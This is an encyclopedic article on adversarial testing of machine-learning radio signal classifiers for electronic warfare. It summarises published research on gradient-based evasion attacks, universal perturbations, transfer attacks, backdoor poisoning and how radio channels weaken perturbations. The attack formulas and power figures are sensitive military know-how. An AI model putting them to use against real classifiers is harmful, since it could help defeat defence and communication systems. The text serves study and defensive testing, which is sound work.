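# Adversarial testing of AI models in simulated electronic warfare environments

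## Radio signals, learned models and simulated tests

Electronic warfare (EW) is the use of radio energy to sense, deceive or disrupt an opponent, and the protection of one's own use of the radio spectrum. Much of the work consists of recognising signals and choosing frequencies. Engineers increasingly give both jobs to machine-learning models, which learn from examples, whereas older equipment follows rules written by people. An opponent can deliberately cause these models to make errors. In adversarial testing, a team plays the opponent and searches for such errors before the equipment enters service. Live jamming is expensive and hard to repeat, so the team does most of its work with simulated signals in simulated environments.

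The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2022), divides EW into electronic attack, which degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum; electronic protection, which keeps the spectrum open for friendly equipment; and EW support, which identifies and catalogues emissions. A warship close to a hostile coast can face all three at once. Its receiver picks up every emitter (anything that transmits a radio signal) in range, including the navigation radars of fishing boats, an airport radar and perhaps the radar of a missile battery. The crew must identify each one within seconds, because the right countermeasure depends on what it is. Meanwhile, the ship's radio has to find a free frequency to reach a helicopter. The opponent jams some channels, watches where the radio goes next, and switches on a transmitter that imitates the radar of a fishing boat or of a missile battery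 that isn't there.

Electronic warfare equipment traditionally identifies signals using a library. The trade article *How to Test a Cognitive EW System*, in Mobility Engineering, describes how the equipment compares each signal it receives with a large stored collection of known threats and looks up the countermeasure that works against the match. This works poorly when a radar changes its behavior or when hundreds of emitters overlap. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing*, Lang, Fu and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 600 papers, most of them from the preceding five years. They give a similar reason for the turn to learned models, which is that older methods had shown their limits in crowded surroundings, especially in classifying targets.

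### What a classifier receives

A receiver turns the voltage on its antenna into numbers, and the form of those numbers strongly affects how a classifier works and how someone could attack it. The rawest form in common use is the I/Q sample, a pair of numbers recording the signal's amplitude and phase at one instant. I (in-phase) measures how far the signal lines up with a reference wave inside the receiver, and Q (quadrature) how far it lines up with the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The amplitude is $\sqrt{I^2+Q^2}$ and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q), so a sample of (0.6, 0.8) has amplitude 1 and a phase of about 53 degrees.

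Transmitters carry information by changing these two quantities. In quadrature phase-shift keying, a common scheme, the phase jumps among four values 90 degrees apart, and each value stands for two bits. Samples from a clean recording cluster around four points when plotted. Other schemes give eight points on a circle, or sixteen in a grid. Modulation classification means identifying the scheme from the samples alone. A learned classifier takes a short window of samples, usually as an array with one row for I and one for Q, passes it through layers of adjustable weights, and outputs a score for each scheme on its list. The scheme with the highest score is the classifier's answer. In the basic design the list has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier assigns a listed scheme even to a signal that uses an unlisted one.

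A spectrogram is a picture of the same recording. Software cuts the samples into short overlapping pieces, computes how much power each piece contains at each frequency, and sets the results side by side, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A radio that hops between frequencies leaves scattered dashes, and a radar that sweeps its frequency leaves slanting lines. Engineers can analyze this picture with neural networks designed for photographs. It also shows which parts of the band are empty, which a model that chooses frequencies needs as input. However, with pieces one millisecond long, frequencies less than about one kilohertz apart blur together, and shorter pieces blur them further. The usual spectrogram also drops the phase. An attacker with access to the stored picture can change any pixel, but many altered pictures correspond to no signal that a transmitter could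 send.

Radar receivers often keep far less, storing each pulse as a pulse descriptor word, a short list of measurements. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization*, list the usual entries as pulse width, carrier frequency, amplitude, time of arrival and direction of arrival. Subtracting each arrival time from the next gives the pulse repetition interval, which they treat as the main clue to an emitter's identity. Some radars hold the interval constant, some jitter it at random, and some cycle through a fixed set of values. Before any of this is useful, software has to sort the mixed stream of pulses by emitter, a step called deinterleaving.

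The classifier then receives a sequence of short rows of numbers, closer to a line of text than to an image. In *Radar Emitter Classification with Attribute-Specific Recurrent Neural Networks*, Notaro, Paschali and colleagues (2019) used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Their radar simulation software produced 60,910 training sequences from 17 classes of emitter on aircraft, on ships and on the ground. The shortest sequences had seven or eight pulses and the longest had 512. The network received each pulse's repetition interval, width and radio frequency. Averaged over the classes, it correctly identified about 65 per cent of unseen sequences, the best result among the methods they compared, and it mostly confused emitters of similar type. Because a classifier of this sort makes errors even without an attack, a tester has to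 count how many of the errors seen during an attack were there already.

Some of those errors come from poor recording rather than an adversary. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds. If the receiver misses one, the sequence contains an interval of 2,000. If a stray pulse arrives 300 microseconds after a real one, a single interval becomes two, of 300 and 700. Wu and colleagues trained several classifiers on sequences from ten emitters, with 20 per cent of the pulses missing and an average of four stray pulses for every ten real ones. The sequences were synthetic because secrecy around radar emitters leaves almost no public recordings. One established network scored 94.2 per cent when the test conditions matched the training conditions, but 52.2 per cent with half the pulses missing and twice the rate of stray ones. Its score also fell, to 87.0 per cent, on sequences cleaner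 than those it had learned from, so part of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test conditions rather than from noise. Their own method, which trains on artificially varied copies of the data, scored 72.6 per cent in the worst case. None of the errors in this experiment were chosen to fool the model, so an adversarial test has to show more damage than errors like these cause.

### Decibels, with one example

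Radio engineers compare two powers in decibels (dB) by taking ten times the base-ten logarithm of their ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB roughly a factor of two. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels.

If a signal reaches the receiver with a power of 100 units and the noise has a power of 1 unit, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 20 dB. If an attacker then adds a disturbance with a power of 0.1 units, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares the attacker's power with the noise power, is −10 dB, and the disturbance is 30 dB below the signal. On a power meter, the disturbance would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations in the noise. Attack papers on signal classifiers tend to report results against SNR and PNR. A result without them is hard to interpret, because any attacker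 with enough power can drown out a signal.

However, the same SNR can describe noise added at different stages of a test. Notaro and colleagues added random noise of up to 10 per cent of the signal's magnitude. They equate this with an SNR of 20 dB, which they say is near the minimum that most EW systems require. Most of the classifiers they compared stayed fairly steady, but they added the noise to the pulse sequences after the simulated receiver had detected and sorted the pulses. Noise at a real antenna also makes a receiver miss pulses and register false ones, and those faults caused the drop in performance in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

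### Kinds of attack

*Evasion* alters an input at the moment of use so that a trained model errs. Its usual tool is the adversarial perturbation, a small change computed for the purpose. During training, software calculates how each weight should move to reduce the model's error. An attacker runs a related calculation on the input and moves it so as to increase the error. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the altered input is

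$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error and $\varepsilon$ the size of the permitted change. Every number in the input shifts by the same small amount, up or down, whichever makes things worse for the model. With I/Q samples the attacker can build the change into its own transmission, or send it from a second transmitter so that the two signals add up at the victim's antenna.

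Radio puts limits on this that photographs do not. If the attacker alters its own message, its own side still has to be able to read it. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a paper on sensing people and objects by means of radio waves, names three further differences from attacks on images or text: rules on which frequencies a transmitter may occupy, the constraints of the modulation scheme, and receivers that distort what they receive. (An enemy in wartime will presumably not worry much about the first.)

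In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker changes recordings or labels in the training set, and the finished model carries the resulting fault into service. Testers are most concerned about backdoors, in which the attacker adds a chosen pattern and a wrong label to some training examples, and the model learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. The model performs normally on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) proposes a physical attack of this type on signal classifiers. In principle, EW is unusually open to poisoning because some of the training data has to come from recordings of the opponent's own transmissions.

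*Deception by a whole false signal* uses a signal designed to pass for something else, like the imitation fishing-boat radar off the warship's coast, rather than a small change to a signal. The classifier may be working as designed when it mislabels such a signal, and a human analyst might well agree with it. *ZK-SenseLM* points to a newer form in which a generative model produces physically plausible signals that get past spectrum monitors and bias the result.

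Plain jamming is the baseline that any sophisticated attack should have to beat. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. They used voice recordings of the kind that signals intelligence might collect. A speaker-identification model named the right speaker 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated adversarial perturbation reduced that to 70 per cent, while added static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison was slightly unfair to the perturbation, which had been designed against a different kind of model, one that transcribes speech. Even so, testing only the sophisticated attack would have missed the larger drops in accuracy.

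The RAND report concludes that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies. The team studied hiding, which produces false negatives, and left decoys, which produce false positives, for later work. In signals intelligence, it examined voice communications but not radar signals, partly because public voice data is plentiful and partly to keep the report unclassified. The team therefore did not test deceptive emitters or pulse classifiers.

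### What the attacker knows, and how the attack arrives

A white-box attack is made with access to the model's internal parameters, and a black-box attack is made without it. A black-box attacker typically trains a substitute model, computes an attack on it, and then tries that attack on the real model. If the attack also works there, it has "transferred".

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker, using a small image classifier with a clean accuracy of 73 per cent. A white-box attack reduced accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had the architecture and training data but not the parameters reduced it to 10 per cent. With the training data alone the figure was 16 per cent, with the architecture alone 15, and with neither 18. Secrecy therefore preserved at most ten percentage points of accuracy, and 18 per cent is still too low for the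 model to be useful. The researchers warn against reading too much into these results, because the model was deliberately simple and the attacker's images came from the same very uniform collection as the defender's, which makes it easy to train a good substitute model. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor weakened the attack by only two percentage points.

It is hard to say how the figures would carry over to radio. An opponent rarely sees the output of a classifier aboard a ship, so it usually cannot check its guesses. When a radio changes frequency, however, anyone with a receiver can detect which frequency it chooses, and a black-box attacker can learn from those choices.

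How an attack reaches the model matters as much as what the attacker knows. Many published attacks edit a stored input directly. An over-the-air attack has to be transmitted through the channel, which is everything that alters a signal between transmitter and receiver, including loss, delay, reflections and phase rotation. Zhang and colleagues observe that an enemy able to edit data inside a military network could do worse things than fool a classifier, so they treat physical delivery as the realistic case. In their own trials, patterns pasted digitally into images cut the detection of a vehicle almost to zero, but printed versions stopped working once the camera drone flew above roughly 100 feet. When the team sent voice clips over a small software-controlled radio, the received audio was too noisy for automatic transcription even when nobody had tampered with the clip, so this trial is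 a poor test of the attack.

### The ladder of tests

Test teams deal with that gap by moving in steps from computed signals towards real ones, a practice older than learned models. The US Department of Defense's *A Description of the DoD Test and Evaluation Process for Electronic Warfare* (June 1994) put into immediate effect a standard test process for EW systems, which Congress had required.

The most basic form of testing is software simulation. A program generates the signals, the channel, the noise and the opponent, and the model under test is itself a program. The tester knows the true label of every signal, can set the SNR exactly, and can run the same engagement ten thousand times while changing one variable. White-box attacks are also easiest to compute in this setting. Simulation is cheap, but its results are harder to trust because it includes only the effects that someone programmed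 into it. If the programmer left out reflections, the tests can't show how they would affect an attack.

An emulator passes signals from real radios through a channel that is still computed from a model. The radios add the effects of real electronics, such as oscillator drift, amplifier distortion and clock mismatch. An attack that must align with the victim's signal to within a fraction of a cycle encounters these effects for the first time. However, the test has to run in real time and can use only as many radios as the laboratory owns.

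In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment receives simulated signals or surroundings. Laboratories differ on where to draw the line between this and emulation, but the object under test is now the EW system itself, with its own receiver, processor and software. *A Cost Effective Approach to Simulation for Electronic Warfare Systems*, an article in the trade publication Microwave Journal, describes feeding the complete system a detailed radio scenario to see how it performs, and recommends using this step to tune algorithms and compare jamming tactics. A classifier that did well on stored samples may answer too late, or receive pulses that the real front end has distorted. The test requires a prototype and signal generators that can simulate the emitters along a whole coastline. The article adds a further stage, in which engineers install the system on its aircraft or ship and test it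 there against a full set of simulated emitters.

On an open-air range, signals travel through real air and over real ground between moving antennas, so testers do not have to model the channel. Microwave Journal calls this stage very costly and the least repeatable, and advises doing as much of the evaluation as possible before it. Poor repeatability is a particular problem for adversarial testing, because if an attack works one day and fails the next, the team may not be able to tell whether the defence improved or the weather changed. Jamming in the open also disrupts other users of the band, and outsiders can listen in. Even a range does not reproduce a battle, so testers measure narrower outcomes, such as whether the system identified a given radar in time, and extrapolate from those.

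This arrangement works less well for learned models at every level. The traditional method, according to Mobility Engineering, is to define scenarios in advance, simulate the threats and assess how the system dealt with them. That suits equipment that responds to the same threat in the same way each time. If a system adapts as it goes, its response depends on what it met earlier, so a second run of a scenario does not repeat the first unless the team resets the model. A scripted opponent is also a weak test, because a real one would adapt.

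The highest level of testing is actual use, where the opponent is real and the tester controls nothing. Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with the radio and radar devices of the Second World War, which armed forces used although they knew the other side could defeat them. Drawing on Alfred Price's history of the period, *Instruments of Darkness*, they find that what mattered most was how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it, and issued another. For a learned model, they estimate hours to distribute a software update, days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, and weeks to train the people who use it. They don't estimate the time needed to notice the attack, which they describe as highly variable and partly a matter of luck. The comparison with the 1940s is weakest here, because an operator whose radar screen filled with false echoes generally knew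 that something was wrong. If a classifier labels a missile radar as a fishing boat, its operator may have no sign of the error.

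## The first learned signal classifiers and the first attacks on them, 2016–2018

For decades before 2016, software recognised modulation schemes mostly by computing statistics that engineers had designed by hand. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) instead trained a neural network directly on I/Q samples, so that it learned the features that distinguish one scheme from another.

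Training requires many labelled examples, which the researchers generated with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for building radios in software. Their defence of synthetic data is sound for the transmitter, because a transmitter computes its signal from known rules and a program that follows the same rules produces the same signal. The realism of the simulated channel, however, depends on the quality of the channel model.

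O'Shea and West (2016) describe how they generated their dataset in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. For the digital modulation schemes, they transmitted the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that every symbol occurred equally often, and for the analogue ones, the first episode of the podcast *Serial*. A channel simulator then added clock drift, carrier frequency drift, fading from reflections, and thermal noise. Finally, they cut the output into windows of 128 samples and scaled each window to the same energy, so that a network could not learn from features that existed only in the simulation.

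The 2016 dataset covers 11 modulation schemes, eight digital and three analogue, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, to +20 dB. Each window lasts about 128 microseconds and holds 8 to 16 symbols (the successive phase or amplitude settings that carry the bits), which gives the classifier very little information.

The best network has four layers. The first slides 256 filters, each three samples wide, along the I and Q rows. The second applies 80 filters that combine the two rows. The third has 256 units that weigh the results, and the last outputs 11 scores. During training, the software switched off a random 60 per cent of the units at each step, which reduces overfitting to the training examples. Training took about 23 minutes on one graphics card.

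At +18 dB, almost all the remaining errors came from confusing the schemes within two pairs, and O'Shea and colleagues explained both. Eight-phase keying includes the four phases of quadrature keying, so a short run of symbols may fit either. Two of the analogue schemes look identical whenever the podcast's speaker pauses, because only the carrier is left. At −6 dB, accuracy was around 50 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. At low SNR, the network matched the accuracy of the hand-designed statistics at an SNR 2.5 to 5 dB lower, but above about +5 dB it had no real advantage.

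They also report 87.4 per cent accuracy "across all" SNRs, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. If the examples are spread evenly over the range, about a third of them have SNRs below −6 dB, so the average should be lower. The accuracy at a stated SNR is safer to quote.

A cleaned-up version of the data, RadioML 2016.10A, followed within the year. *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) then added laboratory measurements made with software-controlled radios. The dataset from that study, RadioML 2018.01A, has two million windows of 1,024 samples in 24 schemes, some simulated and some recorded, according to DeepSig, the company that distributes the datasets. All of this work used signals that nobody had tampered with.

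### Military interest, 2017–2018

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had paid for the 2016 network through its Microsystems Technology Office. In August 2017 the office launched the Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme. In DARPA's *The Radio Frequency Spectrum + Machine Learning = A New Wave in Radio Technology* (2017), programme manager Paul Tilghman describes a system that would survey the spectrum, separate important signals from background, and tell genuine devices from signals meant to spoof them.

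The programme's page, DARPA's *RFMLS*, names electronic warfare among the intended uses and lists four tasks:

- recognising an individual transmitter by the tiny flaws in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a software identity;
- altering a radio's own transmissions to make that fingerprint stronger;
- picking out the important signals in a wide band;
- tuning the receiver's hardware to find more of them.

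Fingerprinting defends against impostors, so the programme considered deception from the start. The list doesn't include perturbations computed against the model itself. BAE Systems' *DARPA contract to apply machine learning to the radio frequency spectrum* (2018) records that the defence company received $9.2 million for the first phase. The programme has since ended. *Accelerating RF Autonomy for Uncertain Environments* (2022), a keynote at the wireless security conference WiSec, credits it with speeding up the development of detectors and notes that it concentrated on learning from labelled datasets.

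The US Army held a contest that it called the Army Signal Classification Challenge and that SpaceNews reported as the Blind Signal Classification Challenge. "Blind" means that the software gets little or no prior information about the signal. The Army had recently given troops in Europe new electronic warfare equipment, which picked up more signals than the officers could sort. Jones-Bonbrest (2019), writing for the office that ran the contest, reports in *Cutting through the noise* that more than 150 participants competed for $150,000 between April and August 2018.

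The winning team, from the Aerospace Corporation, described its method in *Deep and Ensemble Learning to Win the Army RCO AI Signal Classification* (Vila, Branchevsky and colleagues, 2019). The training set contained 4.32 million synthetic signals, each 1,024 samples long, in 24 classes (one of them pure noise) and at six SNRs from −10 to +10 dB. Entrants submitted a probability for every class, and the scoring formula penalised confident mistakes. Giving every class equal probability scored about 24 points out of 100. Small networks modelled on the 2016 design scored about 45, and a much deeper one, adapted from image recognition, scored nearly 75. The final system combined a deep network with hand-designed statistics and scored 76. It correctly classified about 87 per cent of signals held back from the training set, with accuracy rising from about 63 per cent at −10 dB to over 95 per cent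 at +10 dB.

In the contest's first test set, an unfamiliar mix of signals was enough to upset the team's deep networks, although no adversary had chosen it. The team estimated that only half of the set resembled the training data, and the networks' scores on it were very low and inconsistent. For that round the team used hand-designed statistics and simpler classifiers instead, and only one competitor beat them. The second test set was 95 per cent like the training data, and the deep networks worked well on it. Vila and colleagues still call the test cases "somewhat unrealistic" because they lacked the imperfections of real radio links.

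By December 2018, engineers had put a machine-learning framework into the sensor hardware of the U.S. Army's Tactical Electronic Warfare System, according to the Army's *Army integrates artificial intelligence and machine learning for electronic warfare* (2018). The Army planned an evaluation at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for 2019 and hoped to have prototypes with selected units by August of that year. The announcement mentions no test against signals altered to fool the software, though one may have taken place.

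### A gradient step with a power limit

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked the 2016 example classifier published with the RadioML 2016.10A dataset. The dataset has 220,000 windows at 20 SNRs from −20 to +18 dB, and they trained the classifier on half of the windows. O'Shea and West had not tuned the classifier for this version of the dataset, so it was not a strong target.

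The fast gradient sign method moves every number in the input by the same amount. Sadeghi and Larsson wanted to limit the total power instead, since power is what a transmitter has to supply. Their step is

$$\mathbf{r} = -\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\theta,\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{\text{target}})}{\left\|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\theta,\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{\text{target}})\right\|_2}, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le p_{\max}.$$

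Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the received window written as 256 numbers, 128 for I and 128 for Q, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the perturbation, the 256 numbers added to it. $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. $\mathbf{y}_{\text{target}}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $L$ is the error measured against that label, so a small $L$ means the classifier is close to choosing it. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ gives how fast $L$ rises as each of the 256 numbers increases. The double bars denote the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and dividing by it gives a direction of length one. The minus sign makes the step reduce $L$, which moves the input towards the wrong label. An attacker who will accept any error can use the true label and a plus sign.

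The attack limits the perturbation's power by capping the step length $\varepsilon$ at $p_{\max}$. For an input of only two numbers with gradient (3, 4), the gradient's length would be 5 and its direction (0.6, 0.8). A step of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ against the gradient would then give a perturbation of (−0.06, −0.08), with an energy of 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, which is $\varepsilon^2$. Each stored window has an energy of 1, so the same step on a real example gives a perturbation with one per cent of the signal's energy, or −20 dB relative to the signal.

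To choose the target label and step length, the algorithm runs a binary search for each candidate label, starting with a step halfway between zero and $p_{\max}$. If the classifier's answer is still correct, it tries a longer step; otherwise, it tries a shorter one. It keeps halving the interval until it finds, to the required precision, the step length at which the answer becomes wrong. It then selects the label that needed the shortest step. The search takes little computation because the gradient for each label is computed only once. It is also rather crude, since it follows one straight line per label and may miss a smaller perturbation that lies off those lines.

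To measure an attack's strength, Sadeghi and Larsson proposed the PNR and a companion to it, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which is the perturbation's power divided by the signal's. In decibels,

$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}.$$

They call a perturbation practically imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or less, meaning it is no stronger than the noise already present.

At all three SNRs plotted, a perturbation about as strong as the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced it considerably.

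### One perturbation for every input

That attack requires the attacker to have the exact window in advance, which Sadeghi and Larsson acknowledge is impractical. They therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a single waveform that causes errors whatever signal it is added to.

They start with a random sample of windows, 50 in their timing test, and compute for each the direction that most quickly increases the error on its true label. Each direction $\mathbf{n}_i$ has length one. Stacking them gives a matrix with one row per window, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one that makes

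$$\sum_i (\mathbf{n}_i \cdot \mathbf{v})^2$$

as large as possible. This is the direction the individual attacks have most in common. Multiplied by $p_{\max}$, it is the universal perturbation. (Because of the square, $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$ do equally well in the sum, and the published recipe doesn't say which to send. An attacker could try both.) The calculation took 0.3 seconds, while an existing method from image recognition took 20 to 30 seconds and fooled the classifier less often.

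The universal perturbation cut accuracy by half with a tenth of the signal's power, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB. Random noise of the same power did much less damage. The universal perturbation doesn't require access to the input, but it is less effective than one tailored to that input. At an SNR of 10 dB, where a perturbation of this power is as strong as the noise, a tailored one reduced accuracy to zero.

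The attack still required access to the target's weights and exact timing. Sadeghi and Larsson removed the first requirement by computing the perturbation on a substitute network with a quite different, fully connected design. They removed the second by shifting the perturbation by a random number of samples, wrapping the end of the window around to the beginning. The resulting attack was nearly as damaging as the white-box version. However, RadioML 2016.10A is the only dataset they describe, so the substitute was presumably trained on the same simulated signals as the target. An opponent in the field would have to collect its own training signals.

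### What the design assumes

Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but in their experiment a computer adds the perturbation $\mathbf{r}$ directly to the stored window $\mathbf{x}$. There is no channel or synchronisation error, so each value in $\mathbf{r}$ is added to the intended sample at the intended strength.

In the tailored attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from a stored window that already includes the receiver's own thermal noise. In the field, the attacker would have to predict that random noise inside someone else's equipment. It would also need the end of the window before it could compute what to send at the beginning.

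A universal perturbation avoids both problems, and the random shifts cover simple delay but not changes in phase. A radio wave at 1 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 30 centimetres, so moving the attacker's antenna 15 centimetres further away reverses the sign of every number in the perturbation as it arrives. Reflections and a small mismatch in carrier frequency distort it in more complicated ways. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, found only one recent publication on such attacks in radio and considered it unclear whether the effect would persist over the air. Experiments with attacks sent by radio came later.

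The finding about the classifier itself still holds, however a perturbation might reach the network. After training, very small changes to ordinary signals could make it give wrong answers, but random noise almost never produces those changes. Good accuracy in noise is therefore no evidence that a classifier resists a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same power. The finding that attacks transfer between networks also holds, within one dataset. Researchers working on images had already shown that attacks transfer between networks of different designs, and Sadeghi and Larsson relied on this when they used a substitute network.

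The comparison with jamming is less well supported. Sadeghi and Larsson conclude that an attacker needs significantly less transmit power than a conventional jammer, but they measured power at the classifier's input, where the perturbation arrived exactly as computed. A delay or phase rotation doesn't make noise less harmful, but it may weaken a computed perturbation, so the experiment can't settle how much power either would need at the antenna. The curves may also understate the worst case for the defender, since a more thorough search could find stronger perturbations at the same power.

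### Later classifiers under the same tests

The 2016 network is now outdated, but other designs share its weakness. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation* extended the tests to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) found that they too fail under white-box gradient attacks.

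The attacks have become more thorough. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within a set limit. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses both, along with the fast gradient sign method and an attack based on principal component analysis, and still describes these classifiers' decision boundaries as fragile.

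Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent figures in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a deeper network at an SNR of 10 dB on the 24 schemes of RadioML 2018.01A, where guessing would score about 4 per cent. All the figures below are for classifiers defended either by further training on attacked examples or by a second network that cleans the signal first.

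| Test, at the strongest setting | Training on attacked examples | Cleaning network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 32.1% correct | 61.3% correct |
| DeepFool, another search for a small change | 30.2% correct | 60.1% correct |

Projected gradient descent was more effective against the cleaning network, lowering its score from 70 per cent with no attack to between 37 and 42 per cent, depending on the attack's strength. A variant that builds up momentum from step to step lowered it to 23 per cent. These classifiers do better than the zero score from 2018, but the comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues limit most of their gradient attacks by the change to each number, not by a power ratio. An attack designed around the cleaning network might also lower the score further.

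The test conditions have changed less than the classifiers. DeepSig now offers its old datasets for historical and educational use and advises researchers to build new ones from real data, but Liu and colleagues still used one of the old datasets in 2026. Some researchers also still deliver perturbations digitally. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) designs perturbations to hide a transmission from an eavesdropper's classifier and leaves unknown classifiers and the effect of channel fading to future work.

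## What the radio channel does to an attack, from 2019

Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment left out the channel, which weakens, delays and rotates a transmitted perturbation. From 2019, researchers included these effects in their tests, first by simulating the channel and then by sending perturbations between real radios.

### What arrives at the antenna

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

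$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{H}_t\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{H}_a\,\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{n}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the transmitter's signal, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the perturbation the attacker transmits, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the noise in the receiver. $\mathbf{H}_t$ is the channel from the transmitter, and $\mathbf{H}_a$ is the channel from the attacker. Each holds one complex number per sample. The number's magnitude scales the sample, and its angle rotates the sample's phase. The 2018 attack is the special case in which every number in $\mathbf{H}_a$ is 1.

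A small perturbation changes the classifier's error $L$ by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{H}_a\,\boldsymbol{\delta}),$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the error at the received signal, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer lines the perturbation up with $\mathbf{g}$. If the channel then scales the perturbation by a factor $a$ and rotates it by an angle $\varphi$, the estimate becomes

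$$\Delta L \approx a\,\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\cos\varphi.$$

If a single I/Q sample has gradient (3, 4) and the channel has no loss, a perturbation of length 0.1 aligned with the gradient is (0.06, 0.08). It raises the error by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

| Phase error | Perturbation on arrival | Estimated change in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0.060, 0.080) | +0.50 |
| 60° | (−0.039, 0.092) | +0.25 |
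| 90° | (−0.080, 0.060) | 0 |
| 180° | (−0.060, −0.080) | −0.50 |

A phase error of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees the perturbation helps the classifier. At 1 gigahertz, five centimetres of extra path causes an error of 60 degrees. The attacker can compensate for that error by doubling the amplitude, which takes four times the power, or 6 dB more. At 90 degrees extra power doesn't help, at least while the perturbation is small enough for the linear estimate to hold.

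If the attacker doesn't know the phase at all, every angle is equally likely and the changes in error average out to zero. Accuracy can still fall, because a strong enough perturbation causes a mistake at the third of angles that lie within 60 degrees of the best one for the attacker, while at unfavourable angles it only makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer.

A carrier frequency mismatch makes the perturbation's angle drift during the window. With 128 samples per window, a mismatch of about 0.8 per cent of the sampling rate rotates the perturbation through a full circle. If the gradient is equally strong throughout the window, the stretches that help the attack cancel those that hinder it.

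This arithmetic applies to an attacker with its own antenna. When a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, both travel through the same channel and rotate together, so their relative phase stays as designed. The perturbation may still lose some of its effect, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network treats a rotated signal like the original.

### Hiding from an eavesdropper without losing the message

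Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, simulated a transmitter that perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation scheme. The perturbation is useless to the sender if it also prevents a friendly receiver from decoding the message, so the researchers measured the receiver's bit error rate (the share of bits it gets wrong) alongside the classifier's accuracy.

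They used the fast gradient sign method with full knowledge of the classifier, a version of the 2016 network with wider filters. When they edited the stored input directly and added no noise, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal pushed accuracy below random guessing. Plain noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. They regard direct access to the input as the worst case for the classifier, though a less realistic one.

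Longer input windows made the classifier more accurate on clean signals but more vulnerable to strong attacks. Of three networks with windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples, the longest was the most accurate when the perturbation was very weak. Once the perturbation came within 15 dB of the signal, the order reversed, with the shortest the most accurate. Flowers and colleagues had expected this because a longer window also lets in more of the attacker's energy.

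They then added noise after the perturbation, as a real receiver would. The results depended heavily on the modulation scheme. Two-phase keying, which carries one bit per symbol, worked well for the sender. At SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal reduced the classifier's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable effect on the bit error rate. At 10 dB, with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal (a PNR of 2 dB), the classifier was still correct 20 per cent of the time, and the sender needed about 2 dB more transmit power to keep its bit error rate unchanged. With four-phase keying, getting accuracy below 20 per cent required about 4 dB of extra power.

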